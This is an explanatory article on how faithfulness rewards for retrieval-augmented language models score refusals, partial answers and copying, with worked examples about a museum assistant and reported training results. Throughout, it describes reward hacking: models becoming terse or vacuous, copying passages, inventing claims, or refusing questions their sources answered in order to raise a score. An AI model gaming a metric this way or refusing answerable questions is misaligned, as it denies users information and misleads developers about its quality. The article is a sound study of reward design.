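# How faithfulness rewards should treat abstention and partial answers

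## What is a faithfulness reward, and what can a model do when the evidence runs out?

A faithfulness reward is a training score that rises with how well a given set of sources supports what a language model writes. Developers use it because search assistants and document chatbots often make fluent statements that have no basis in the documents they are given. For example, Moonshot AI trained a sentence-level faithfulness judge and used it as a reward model for Kimi K2, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

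A model can raise its faithfulness score by grounding its statements better, but also by making fewer statements, making safer ones, or copying from the sources. The choice among these matters most when the sources cover only part of the user's question, because the model must then handle the rest in some way.

### Answering from supplied passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match the user's question. The software adds those passages to the model's prompt alongside the question, and the model then writes an answer. There are usually only a few passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave their models between one and five per question.

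A museum might run such an assistant on its website. A visitor asks about opening hours, the ticket price and wheelchair access. The search returns passages that give the hours and the price but contain nothing about access. The model cannot determine whether the search missed the right page or the museum never wrote one.

Context is sufficient when the supplied sources contain enough to answer the question. The museum's passages are sufficient for two parts of the question but not for the whole. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, judge sufficiency for the question as a whole. If the documents are insufficient, they count the question as unanswerable and want the model to apologize for not finding the answer in the search results. That rule does not easily accommodate the museum visitor, who could get two of the three answers.

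Good passages do not guarantee a faithful answer either. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by several systems against Wikipedia. One system, PerplexityAI, had a search engine and could have earned a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page, but it scored 71.5%.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the sources supplied to the model, and factual if it is true. If the model is given a museum's website that still shows last year's ticket price and repeats that price, its answer is faithful but wrong. If the building has a ramp that the website doesn't mention, and the model says so from its training, that claim is unfaithful even though it is true.

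Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, had annotators label each sentence of a set of search-engine answers twice, first against the supporting documents and then for truth, which gives all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and true or false. In their opening example, a model is asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the model answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1949, but he wrote it in 1948. They present this as a model relying too heavily on a correct but misleading source. A strict reader would call the answer unfaithful as well as false, since "published in 1949" does not imply "written in 1949", while a looser reader would call it faithful. Much of what a faithfulness reward does in practice depends on how strictly it judges such inferences.

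Human-written summaries can also be true without being faithful to the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people who summarised research papers for a lay audience added true background that the papers did not contain. Their scores fell when graders could consult only the source paper, and recovered once graders could use the web. Because unsupported sentences can still be true, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) proposes one label for sentences that outside knowledge supports and another for fabricated ones. A plain faithfulness reward gives no credit for either kind.

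Rewards can also target factuality. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built one that extracts the statements in an answer, searches the web for evidence and checks each statement against it. The tool they started from took about two minutes per answer, and they had to cut that to under five seconds before they could train with it. A faithfulness reward takes less computation because the evidence is already in the prompt and no search is needed, but it inherits every gap and error in the passages.

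### From an answer to a score

The usual scoring procedure has three steps. Software splits the answer into claims, meaning short statements that can each be checked alone. A checker, which is a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim or sentence, then goes through them one at a time. The score is the supported share:

supported share = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims

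*It's All Training* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks a model what it knows about Scipio Africanus. A second, strong model breaks the reply into statements, usually 5 to 25, such as "Scipio Africanus was a Roman general" and "Scipio Africanus lived from 236 to 183 BCE". It then checks each statement against the Wikipedia article and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Only supported statements count towards the score, so a statement the article doesn't address lowers the score as much as one it contradicts.

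Min and colleagues introduced this measure, and they scored individual facts because a single sentence can contain both supported and unsupported ones. In 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed the two kinds. Their formula weights every fact equally, regardless of how much it matters to the user, and averages only over the prompts that the model did not decline. They checked facts about people against Wikipedia, so their scores are closer to factuality than faithfulness. The same formula gives a faithfulness score when the facts are checked against the passages in the prompt instead.

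Many rewards score whole sentences, which avoids the splitting step. Pham and colleagues use a checker that returns the probability that the passages support a sentence. A sentence counts as supported at 0.5 or above, and the reward is the share of supported sentences. A small problem with this approach is that some sentences assert nothing. The checker prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires support for every factual claim in a sentence and tells the checker to reject when in doubt, but it treats a bare connective such as "In summary," as faithful.

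Pham and colleagues tested the checker behind their reward against human labels and found a balanced accuracy of 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. During training, a model encounters the checker's errors thousands of times, and they affect what it learns. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), an early use of a checker as a reward, warned that training cannot remove mistakes the checker does not detect.

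### How training uses the score

The score becomes a training signal through reinforcement learning: the model writes, the reward grades, and an update makes well-graded text more likely. The method that recurs in this literature is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a group of answers, 64 in the original work and 8 in that of Pham and colleagues. The reward scores every answer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer its advantage:

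advantage = (score of this answer − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four sampled answers have supported shares of 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two alone.

In this calculation, an answer only needs to score higher than the others in its group, so on a question with poor passages the update reinforces the highest-scoring response, even if its score is low. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps, so shares of 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 would produce the same four advantages. Chen and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide. Every word of an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer, so an unsupported sentence in a high-scoring answer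 becomes more likely along with the rest of it.

Standard GRPO adds a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text and subtracts a multiple of the divergence. *DeepSeekMath* and the experiments of Pham and colleagues both use a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty is optional, and *ReAG* (2025), a system that answers questions about images from retrieved passages, omits it because, according to the paper, it restricts exploration too much.

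The KL penalty offers limited protection against a badly designed reward. Pham and colleagues cite a known result that, at the ideal end point of penalised training, the probability of each answer equals its starting probability times exp(reward ÷ coefficient), up to rescaling. With a coefficient of 0.04, an advantage of 0.1 in supported share multiplies the relative odds of an answer by exp(2.5), or about twelve. Real training stops well short of that end point, but the formula shows that the penalty limits how far the model moves without changing which answers earn more reward.

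### Six replies to the museum visitor

In the museum example, suppose the model drafts one claim on each part of the question, and the checker has a 0.95 chance of finding the claim about opening hours supported, 0.80 for the ticket price and 0.30 for wheelchair access. The figure for the price is lower than for the hours because price lists have concessions and exceptions that a model can garble. The passages do not cover wheelchair access, but its figure is above zero because checkers make mistakes, and a lenient one might accept a stray mention of a lift as support. All three figures are chances of passing the checker, so the chance that the museum actually has step-free access could still be high.

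The model could send any of these six replies.

| Response | Possible wording | What the visitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts, the third invented | "Open 10 to 5, tickets €12, step-free access throughout." | Hours and price, plus a statement about access that has no basis |
| Two parts and a notice | "Open 10 to 5, tickets €12. The information I have does not cover wheelchair access." | Hours, price, and the need to ask someone about access |
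| Hours only | "Open 10 to 5." | Hours |
| Full refusal | "I could not find an answer to your question." | Nothing, though two of the answers were there |
| Copied passages | Whole paragraphs from the website, word for word | Hours and price, after some searching |
| Restated question | "You can visit during opening hours with a ticket." | Nothing |

The reply with two parts and a notice serves the visitor best because it gives all the relevant information in the passages and notes what is missing, so a wheelchair user knows to phone ahead. The invented reply looks more complete, and it would do little harm to a visitor who was only curious about access. But it is the worst of the six for a visitor who depends on the answer, because it removes the reason to check.

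The other responses fall in between. The hours alone are useful, but the visitor can't tell that a price was available. The refusal misleads nobody about access, but it wastes what the search found. Copied text is reliable as far as it goes, and Pham and colleagues allow that some applications prefer verbatim quotation, but here the visitor has to find the answer in it and notice that it never mentions access. The restated question is a vacuous sentence, one that counts as supported but says no more than the question did, so it helps nobody.

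### Different ways of saying less

Researchers use the word "abstention" for several of these behaviours. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusing to answer a query, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and includes refusals on grounds of harm. For a faithfulness reward, it is more useful to define abstention narrowly, as declining to answer because evidence or knowledge is lacking. A safety refusal depends on the request, so the museum's assistant should decline to explain how to disable the alarms even if the passages were complete.

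Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, show the difference with pairs of near-identical prompts. A model has reason to hold back when asked who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, but not when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. It has a different reason, safety, to hold back when asked for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. The two kinds of refusal often sound alike, and their internal representations are related too. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. Classifiers trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge-based refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. Training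 that changes one kind of refusal may therefore shift the other, which is a good reason to count them separately.

A partial answer covers only some of what the user asked, or covers it less specifically, such as "open most of the day" in reply to a question about hours. The model may or may not note what is missing. In a hedge, the model expresses doubt about a claim but still makes it, as in "I am not sure, but I think there is a ramp."

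Graders disagree about how to classify hedged answers. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, would label the reply about the ramp an attempted answer, because that category includes hedged answers and even answers that contain refusal language. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) lists "I am not sure" among its examples of abstention. Wen and colleagues call a mixture of answer and hedge partial abstention. Pham and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if every sentence in it declines to answer. Abstention rates from these works can't be compared without knowing how each grader treats replies like the one about the ramp.

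A terse answer is a short one, whether or not it withholds information. "10 to 5, €12" is terse but withholds nothing that the passages contain, while a refusal can run to a full paragraph. Answers can also get shorter as refusals become rarer. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the supported share with GRPO and no KL penalty, its average answer to a set of ambiguous factual questions shrank from 73.5 words to 13.7, while its refusals fell from 6.1% to zero. Anyone who tracked only the refusal rate would have concluded that the model had become more forthcoming.

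## What do faithfulness scores give to a refusal or a very short answer?

A model can raise its supported share without improving a single sentence, by leaving out the claims it is least sure of. In the museum example, the claims about hours, price and access have chances of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 of passing the checker. The expected share is the average of the chances for whichever claims the model includes:

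- hours, price and access: (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.683
- hours and price: (0.95 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.875
- hours alone: 0.95

Cutting the answer from three parts to two removes the invented claim about access, which is what a developer wants. Cutting it from two parts to one also raises the expected score, even though it removes the ticket price, which the visitor asked for and the passages contain. An extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of passing is higher than the average for the claims already in the answer. The best strategy under this score is therefore to state only the claim most likely to pass.

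If the claims about hours and price both pass, the two-part reply scores 1, the same as the reply with the hours alone, so including the price doesn't raise the score. If only the price claim fails, the two-part reply scores 0.5, while the shorter one still scores 1. Including the price raises the score only when the hours claim fails and the price claim passes. If the claims pass or fail independently, that happens 4% of the time, whereas the hours claim passes and the price claim fails 19% of the time.

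If a GRPO group contains one reply of each kind and each earns its expected score, the advantages are −1.36 for the three-part reply, +0.35 for the two-part reply and +1.01 for the reply that gives only the hours. The update therefore reinforces the shortest reply about three times as strongly as the two-part reply, even though the two-part reply serves the visitor better.

In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, facts near the end were much less accurate than facts near the beginning, for all three systems. They suggest two reasons: common facts such as nationality and profession tend to come first, and early errors lead to later ones. A model that stopped after its opening sentences would therefore score higher without knowing any more.

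### Notices about missing information

The score for the reply with two parts and a notice depends on how the checker treats the notice. If the checker ignores the notice, the expected share stays at 0.875. If it accepts the notice as supported, the share is (0.95 + 0.80 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.917. If it rejects the notice because no passage contains such a statement, the share is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.583.

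That last figure is below the 0.683 for the reply with the invented access claim. The checker has a 30% chance of marking the invented claim as supported and no chance of marking the honest notice as supported, so a reward based on this checker would train the model to invent claims. Counting every notice as supported would cause a different problem, because a reply consisting only of notices would score 1.

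### Four ways to score a refusal

The full refusal, "I could not find an answer to your question", makes no claim about the museum. It has zero supported claims out of zero, so its score would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The metric's designer has to score the refusal 0 or 1, leave it out of the average, or check it like any other statement.

The choice can change results a great deal. Min and colleagues leave refusals out, and their published figures make it possible to work out what the other conventions would have given:

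| System (2023) | Prompts declined | Score if a refusal counts as 0 | Published score, refusals left out | Score if a refusal counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.3 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 50.0 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 64.9 | 71.5 | 74.2 |

ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 7.7 points under one convention and by 21.4 under another, with the same answers and the same labels.

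Leaving refusals out also requires a way to recognise them. In the software for FActScore, released by Min (2023), automatic detection is off by default, and the documentation advises users to write their own detector. The two built-in detectors look for set phrases. The generic one, for example, catches replies that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more". Neither would catch the museum refusal. An undetected refusal goes on to the step that splits text into facts. If that step finds no facts, the software leaves the reply out, but if it finds one, the checker judges that fact. Similarly, in the human labelling for the original paper, annotators gave the label "unsupported" to a sentence saying that little information was available about a man named Zamfir Arbore.

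*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a score of 0 to any response without a supported claim. It extracts only claims that a search could verify and ignores advice and opinions, so a plain refusal should yield no claims and score 0, the same as an entirely fabricated answer. The scoring formula comes from SAFE, an evaluator by Wei and colleagues (2024). This rule can strongly affect an average. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method's precision rose from 0.101 to 0.781 when answers without claims were excluded.

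RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, uses the supported share as its faithfulness score. Mohammadi (2026) reports in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* that RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported, and that in a small hand check it marked down replies that had correctly withheld an answer. The groundedness function in TruLens, another evaluation toolkit, splits the response into sentences and tests each one against the whole source with an inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. A refusal is also a sentence, so there is no division by zero. The refusal's score depends on whether the model judges that the museum's web pages imply "I could not find an answer", and a strict model would probably find that they don't.

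A metric can give an empty output a score of 1 without anyone having chosen that result. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gives models a list of claims to write from and measures, among other things, the proportion of outputs with no unsupported claim. Taken literally, that measure counts an empty output as a success. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark avoids this problem by first checking whether a response addresses the request.

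As training rewards, these conventions would push a model in different directions:

| Treatment of a full refusal | Where it occurs | What training would reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | SAFE, VeriScore | Attempting every question, because any claim with some chance of passing beats a refusal |
| Score of 1 | Tests for the absence of unsupported claims, as in He and colleagues | Refusing everything, because even the hours alone earn only 0.95 |
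| No score | FActScore, if it detects the refusal | Neither answering nor refusing directly |
| Unsupported statement | RAGAS | Attempting every question and dropping notices about gaps |
| Verdict of an inference model | TruLens groundedness | Whatever wording of a refusal the inference model accepts |

If a refusal scores 0, a visitor who asks only about wheelchair access is likely to get a made-up answer, since made-up answers score 0.30 on average. Restating the question would score even higher, because the checker almost always passes a sentence with no real content.

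Leaving refusals unscored is roughly neutral within a GRPO group, because removing a refusal has the same effect as giving it the group's mean score, which makes its advantage zero. It creates a bias when a developer uses the average over answered questions to choose between trained models. Suppose half the questions are about opening hours, with a 0.95 chance of passing, and half are about access, with a 0.30 chance. A model that answers everything averages 0.625, while a model that declines every access question averages 0.95. Declining is right for the access questions, but the average would also rise if the model declined questions about prices, which the passages do answer. This is why Min and colleagues report the response rate and the number of facts per answer alongside the score.

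### FActScore's length penalty

The FActScore software also contains a correction for short answers. It multiplies the supported share of an answer with n facts by

exp(1 − γ ÷ n) if n is at most γ, and 1 otherwise.

γ defaults to 10, which is about two sentences according to the documentation. An answer with ten facts keeps its full score, one with five keeps 37% of it, one with three keeps 10%, and one with a single fact keeps about 0.01%.

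For the museum visitor, this reverses the original ranking. The reply with all three parts now has the highest expected score, 0.066, against 0.016 for two parts and 0.0001 for the hours alone. The penalty removes the incentive to be terse, but it rewards the invented claim about access. Setting γ to 2 would fix this case, with scores of 0.875 for two parts, 0.683 for three and 0.349 for the hours alone. That setting works because the passages happen to cover two parts, and a developer who picks one γ for all questions cannot know in advance how many parts the passages will cover.

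The penalty also applies only to answers that receive a score, and a detected refusal does not change the average. A model with only one reliable fact about a person therefore does better by refusing, because stating the fact would receive a score near zero.

None of this matters much for comparing systems, which is what the penalty was built for. According to the documentation, the penalty usually doesn't change how systems rank unless some of them always write very short responses, and the models listed there average between 17 and 61 facts per answer. During training, however, the model can change the length of its answers in response to the reward, so the exact shape of the penalty becomes important.

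### F1@K and the choice of K

SAFE and VeriScore handle short answers by combining two quantities. Precision is the supported share, S ÷ T, for S supported claims out of T. Recall measures how much the answer contains, and reaches its maximum at K supported claims:

recall = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is 0 when S is 0. It is low if either one is low, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

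Suppose K is 3 and the museum assistant gives the hours and the price, both supported. Its precision is 1, its recall is 2 ÷ 3, and its F1@3 is 0.8. If it adds an unsupported claim about access, precision falls to 2 ÷ 3, recall stays the same, and the score drops to 0.67. If the access claim is supported, the score is 1.

As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (K + T)

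It differs from the plain supported share, S ÷ T, mainly in the K in the denominator. The reward of Chen and colleagues adds a smaller number to the denominator, making its factual term S ÷ (1 + T). Amatya and colleagues explain that the added 1 avoids a division by zero when an answer has no claims. It also gives longer answers a higher score at the same precision. The expected scores for the museum replies are as follows, assuming that claims pass or fail independently.

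| Scoring rule | All three parts | Hours and price | Hours only | Highest-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S ÷ T | 0.683 | 0.875 | 0.950 | Hours only |
| S ÷ (1 + T) | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.475 | Hours and price |
| F1@1 | 0.791 | 0.913 | 0.950 | Hours only |
| F1@2 | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.633 | Hours and price |
| F1@3 | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.475 | Hours and price |
| F1@4 | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.380 | All three parts |
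| F1@10 | 0.315 | 0.292 | 0.173 | All three parts |

To maximize its expected score, the model should give only the hours when K is 1, give the hours and the price when K is 2 or 3, and also invent an answer about access when K is 4 or more. Until recall reaches its cap, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of passing exceeds S ÷ (K + T), which is half the current F1@K. This threshold is very low when K is large. If K is 32 and an answer has ten claims, all supported, adding another claim raises the expected score if that claim has more than a 24% chance of passing.

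Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of prompt, as the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested. The values ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for a set of fact-seeking questions. They acknowledge that the metric favours longer outputs, and that a model which answers briefly and to the point scores lower if the other models ramble. The newer of two GPT-3.5 versions wrote 8.6 sentences per response and scored 43.5 on average, while the older one wrote 16 and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to recall.

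Later papers that use the metric define K in different ways. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims rather than the median number of all claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties K to the number of supported facts in a high-quality response. The difference matters when many claims are unsupported. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained model wrote 27.6 claims per biography, of which 12.0 were supported, so counting only supported claims could cut K by more than half.

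Amatya and colleagues also rescored a fixed set of biographies with different values of K. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K from 0.442 to 0.331, and lowered the score of a method that answered in a single sentence from 0.164 to 0.034. The ranking of the methods did not change. But adding one more model to the pool that determines K raised K from 20 to 23, and the only meaningful improvement over the untrained model was then no longer statistically significant.

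If the model must answer from supplied text, the target can come from that text. When a model has to use everything it receives, He and colleagues compute recall as the share of the supplied claims that appear in the response. Each prompt then has its own target, but a low score can mean either that the model invented something or that it left something out. For the museum visitor, the equivalent would be to count the parts of the question that the passages answer. K would then be 2, and the reply with hours and price would score highest. If a visitor asks only about wheelchair access, which the passages don't cover, K is 0 and recall is undefined. He and colleagues avoid this case by requiring every prompt to include enough claims to carry out the instruction.

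## Do faithfulness rewards make models evasive or terse?

Training on faithfulness rewards usually makes models write less, copy more, or both. Some models also refuse more often, while others stop refusing altogether. The outcome depends on the model, the exact form of the reward, and whether training includes a KL penalty.

### Copying and omission in summarisation

Researchers in automatic summarisation met this problem early. A summary that reuses the article's own words is rarely unfaithful, so a system can become more faithful by copying more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying alone improves faithfulness. They divided about four million pairs of a news sentence and its headline into four groups, according to the share of the headline's words that also appear in the sentence. They then fine-tuned the same language model, BART,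 separately on each group and on the full set. None of this training targeted faithfulness. For 200 articles, three annotators per headline judged whether the source supported it.

| Training pairs | Headline words found in the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
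| All pairs | 76.1% | 83.3% |

The four groups form a curve showing how faithful a system can become through copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues then compared two published methods for reducing errors against this curve. Both produced more faithful headlines than the model trained on all pairs (87.2% and 86.3%), but both also copied more, and neither rose above the curve. One rose above it on a second dataset, of how-to articles.

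The models could already write faithful headlines in their own words, though. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to pick the most freely worded faithful headline from the four models' attempts, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, and only 64% of their words came from the source. A plain faithfulness score doesn't favor such headlines over copied ones.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, researchers at Google trained T5 models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. The reward was the log-probability, according to a natural language inference model, that the article implies the summary. A KL penalty kept the summariser close to its starting version. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, changed as follows.

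| | Before | Stronger KL penalty | Weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that pass the checker | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Human raters: fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Human raters: contains the important information | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length (tokens, roughly words) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The run with the weaker penalty also sampled more varied text, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference between the last two columns. Either way, the summaries became more faithful, shorter and somewhat closer to the article's wording, and the raters liked them better.

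The researchers also looked at 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, one summary no longer mentioned that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13, the model had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". A reader who wants the gist of a news story loses little this way, which probably explains the good ratings. The museum visitor asked for particular details, so losing them would matter more.

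The effect on summary length depended heavily on model size. Under the stronger penalty, summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed in length, while those from a 220-million-parameter model shrank to half the length of the reference summaries.

### What the supported share teaches a RAG model

Pham and colleagues ran the most direct test of a faithfulness reward on questions with retrieved passages. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall inside verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages, and authored otherwise. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored, and the checker supports a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones. The answer then has n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a supported sentences. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share n_c ÷ n, gives the reward:

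R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

A model can increase R by making its own sentences more reliable, which raises s_a. If s_c is higher than s_a, it can also increase R by copying more, which raises ρ but doesn't make its own sentences more reliable.

The gap between s_c and s_a is large in practice. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Replacing one authored sentence in a four-sentence answer with a copied one therefore raises the expected reward by only about 0.03, but GRPO can magnify small gaps. In a separate collection of model answers, human annotators also found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker isn't simply biased towards familiar wording.

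GRPO also gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer. Pham and colleagues sampled answers from the untrained models, excluded those with zero advantage, and counted the sentences that the update would make more likely. It favoured 75.5% of the non-vacuous authored sentences that the passages supported, 72.0% of the copied sentences, 58.8% of the vacuous ones, and 20.7% of the authored sentences that the passages did not support. The update therefore discourages most unsupported sentences but barely separates good authored sentences from copied ones, so the paper proposes Authored-Sentence Credit, which scores each sentence separately.

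The training runs used 3,689 questions from ASQA and a second corpus, RAGTruth. The prompt told the models to answer in their own words and to say so if the passages did not contain the answer. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA:

| Training | Supported share | Refusals | Words | Copied text | Vacuous sentences | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 6.1% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
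| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9% | 0.0% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 14.7% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 64.5% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 1.7% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 16.9% | 41.8% |

The vacuous share counts only supported sentences that the model wrote itself. The last column shows how many of ASQA's short reference answers appear in the model's text. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model on pairs of answers, making the answer with the higher supported share more likely.

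After training without a KL penalty, the model wrote no sentences of its own in 81% of its answers, and it gave far fewer of the reference answers. Copying can't explain the whole rise in the reward. At the untrained model's support rates, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score only about 95.8%, so the model must also have learned to pick safer sentences.

With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. Many of these refusals may have been correct. Across all four models and five corpora, a language model judge rated the passages as lacking the answer in 79.0% of the KL-trained models' refusals, compared with 85.4% of the untrained models' refusals. A developer who wants the assistant to decline when its passages are insufficient might welcome some of the added refusals. Overall, though, the same judge slightly favored the untrained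 models' answers, with the KL-trained models winning 43.6% of comparisons when ties count as half.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copied share from the reward, and Pham and colleagues set it just high enough that a copied sentence scores no higher on average than one the model wrote itself. With this penalty, the model refused most questions on ASQA and 95.4% of those in ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions. The reward has no term for refusals, so the incentive must have come from the checker. If refusals had scored 0, the supported share averaged over answers could not have exceeded 35.5%, but it was 92.0%, so the checker must have accepted most refusals as supported. A refusal also avoids the penalty because it contains little or no copied text. These refusals were much less justified, because across all models and corpora, 47.2% of them were on questions that the passages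 answered fully or in part.

The two model families reacted differently to the same reward. These are the averages over five corpora, before and after GRPO with a KL penalty:

| Model | Copied text | Words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% → 27.2% | 97.4 → 83.0 | 4.9% → 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8% → 22.7% | 103.8 → 59.4 | 5.3% → 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0% → 41.3% | 50.4 → 49.4 | 4.7% → 4.0% |
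| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 49.4% | 52.6 → 51.0 | 4.3% → 3.2% |

The Qwen models became evasive, whereas the Llama models mostly copied more and did not refuse more. All four had refused about 5% of questions before training, so the starting rate doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the checker accepts the Qwen models' wording of a refusal more readily, which would be easy to test by running it on both families' refusals.

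Without the KL penalty, Llama-3.1-8B instead gave short, vague answers. The copied share of its ASQA text fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, its answers averaged 7.6 words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It never refused, and its supported share was 99.8%, but it gave only 0.5% of the reference answers.

Pham and colleagues trained each of these baselines only once, so the exact percentages could change with another run. The general pattern is more reliable, since the two penalties led to more copying, more refusals, emptier sentences or much shorter answers in about nine out of ten combinations of model and corpus.

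### Rewards that require every claim to pass

Some developers use an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the checker supports every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise. This reward favors short answers more strongly than the supported share does. For the museum visitor, an answer with only the hours would earn 0.95 on average, one with the hours and ticket price would earn 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and one with all three parts would earn 0.23. Adding the ticket price lowers the average reward by 0.19, compared with 0.075 under the supported share.

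An all-or-nothing reward still favors short answers when every claim is equally reliable. If each claim independently has a 0.95 chance of passing, the expected share of supported claims is 0.95 at any length, but the average all-or-nothing reward falls from 0.74 for six claims to 0.49 for fourteen.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models with such a reward and no KL penalty. On questions about long documents, they found the following:

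| Model | Answers with every claim supported | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 35.0% → 82.3% | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1% → 82.4% | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

The last two columns follow from the published claim counts and claim accuracies. Both models dropped about three supported claims for every unsupported one. The reward included a small deduction, up to 0.2, for answers with little information, but this was evidently too weak to prevent the loss.

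Qwen3-4B also learned to refuse about 30% of requests for biographies, which it had to write from memory. That can't be attributed to the all-or-nothing reward alone, because on the short questions in the same training run, the model earned 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later avoided this complication by testing an all-or-nothing reward with no bonus for refusing. It also scored answers against a checklist, written for each question, of the points a good answer should contain. With this reward, Qwen3-4B's average checklist score fell from 0.459 to 0.334, and its claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. A model based on Llama-8B had larger drops, from 0.364 to 0.163 in checklist score and from 19.4 to 8.6 in claims per answer. In early runs, the Llama-based model shortened its answers so sharply within a few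 steps that the training software had to give a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) combines an all-or-nothing reward with a KL penalty meant to preserve the starting model's correct answers. Pham and colleagues' results with Qwen suggest that such a penalty may preserve some behaviours, such as how much the model copies, better than others.

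### A reproduction of five factuality methods

Amatya and colleagues studied five methods that reward factuality. The models answer from memory, and the checker compares their claims with the web, Wikipedia or a known answer. These methods share the main problem of faithfulness rewards, which is that a model can avoid errors by making fewer claims.

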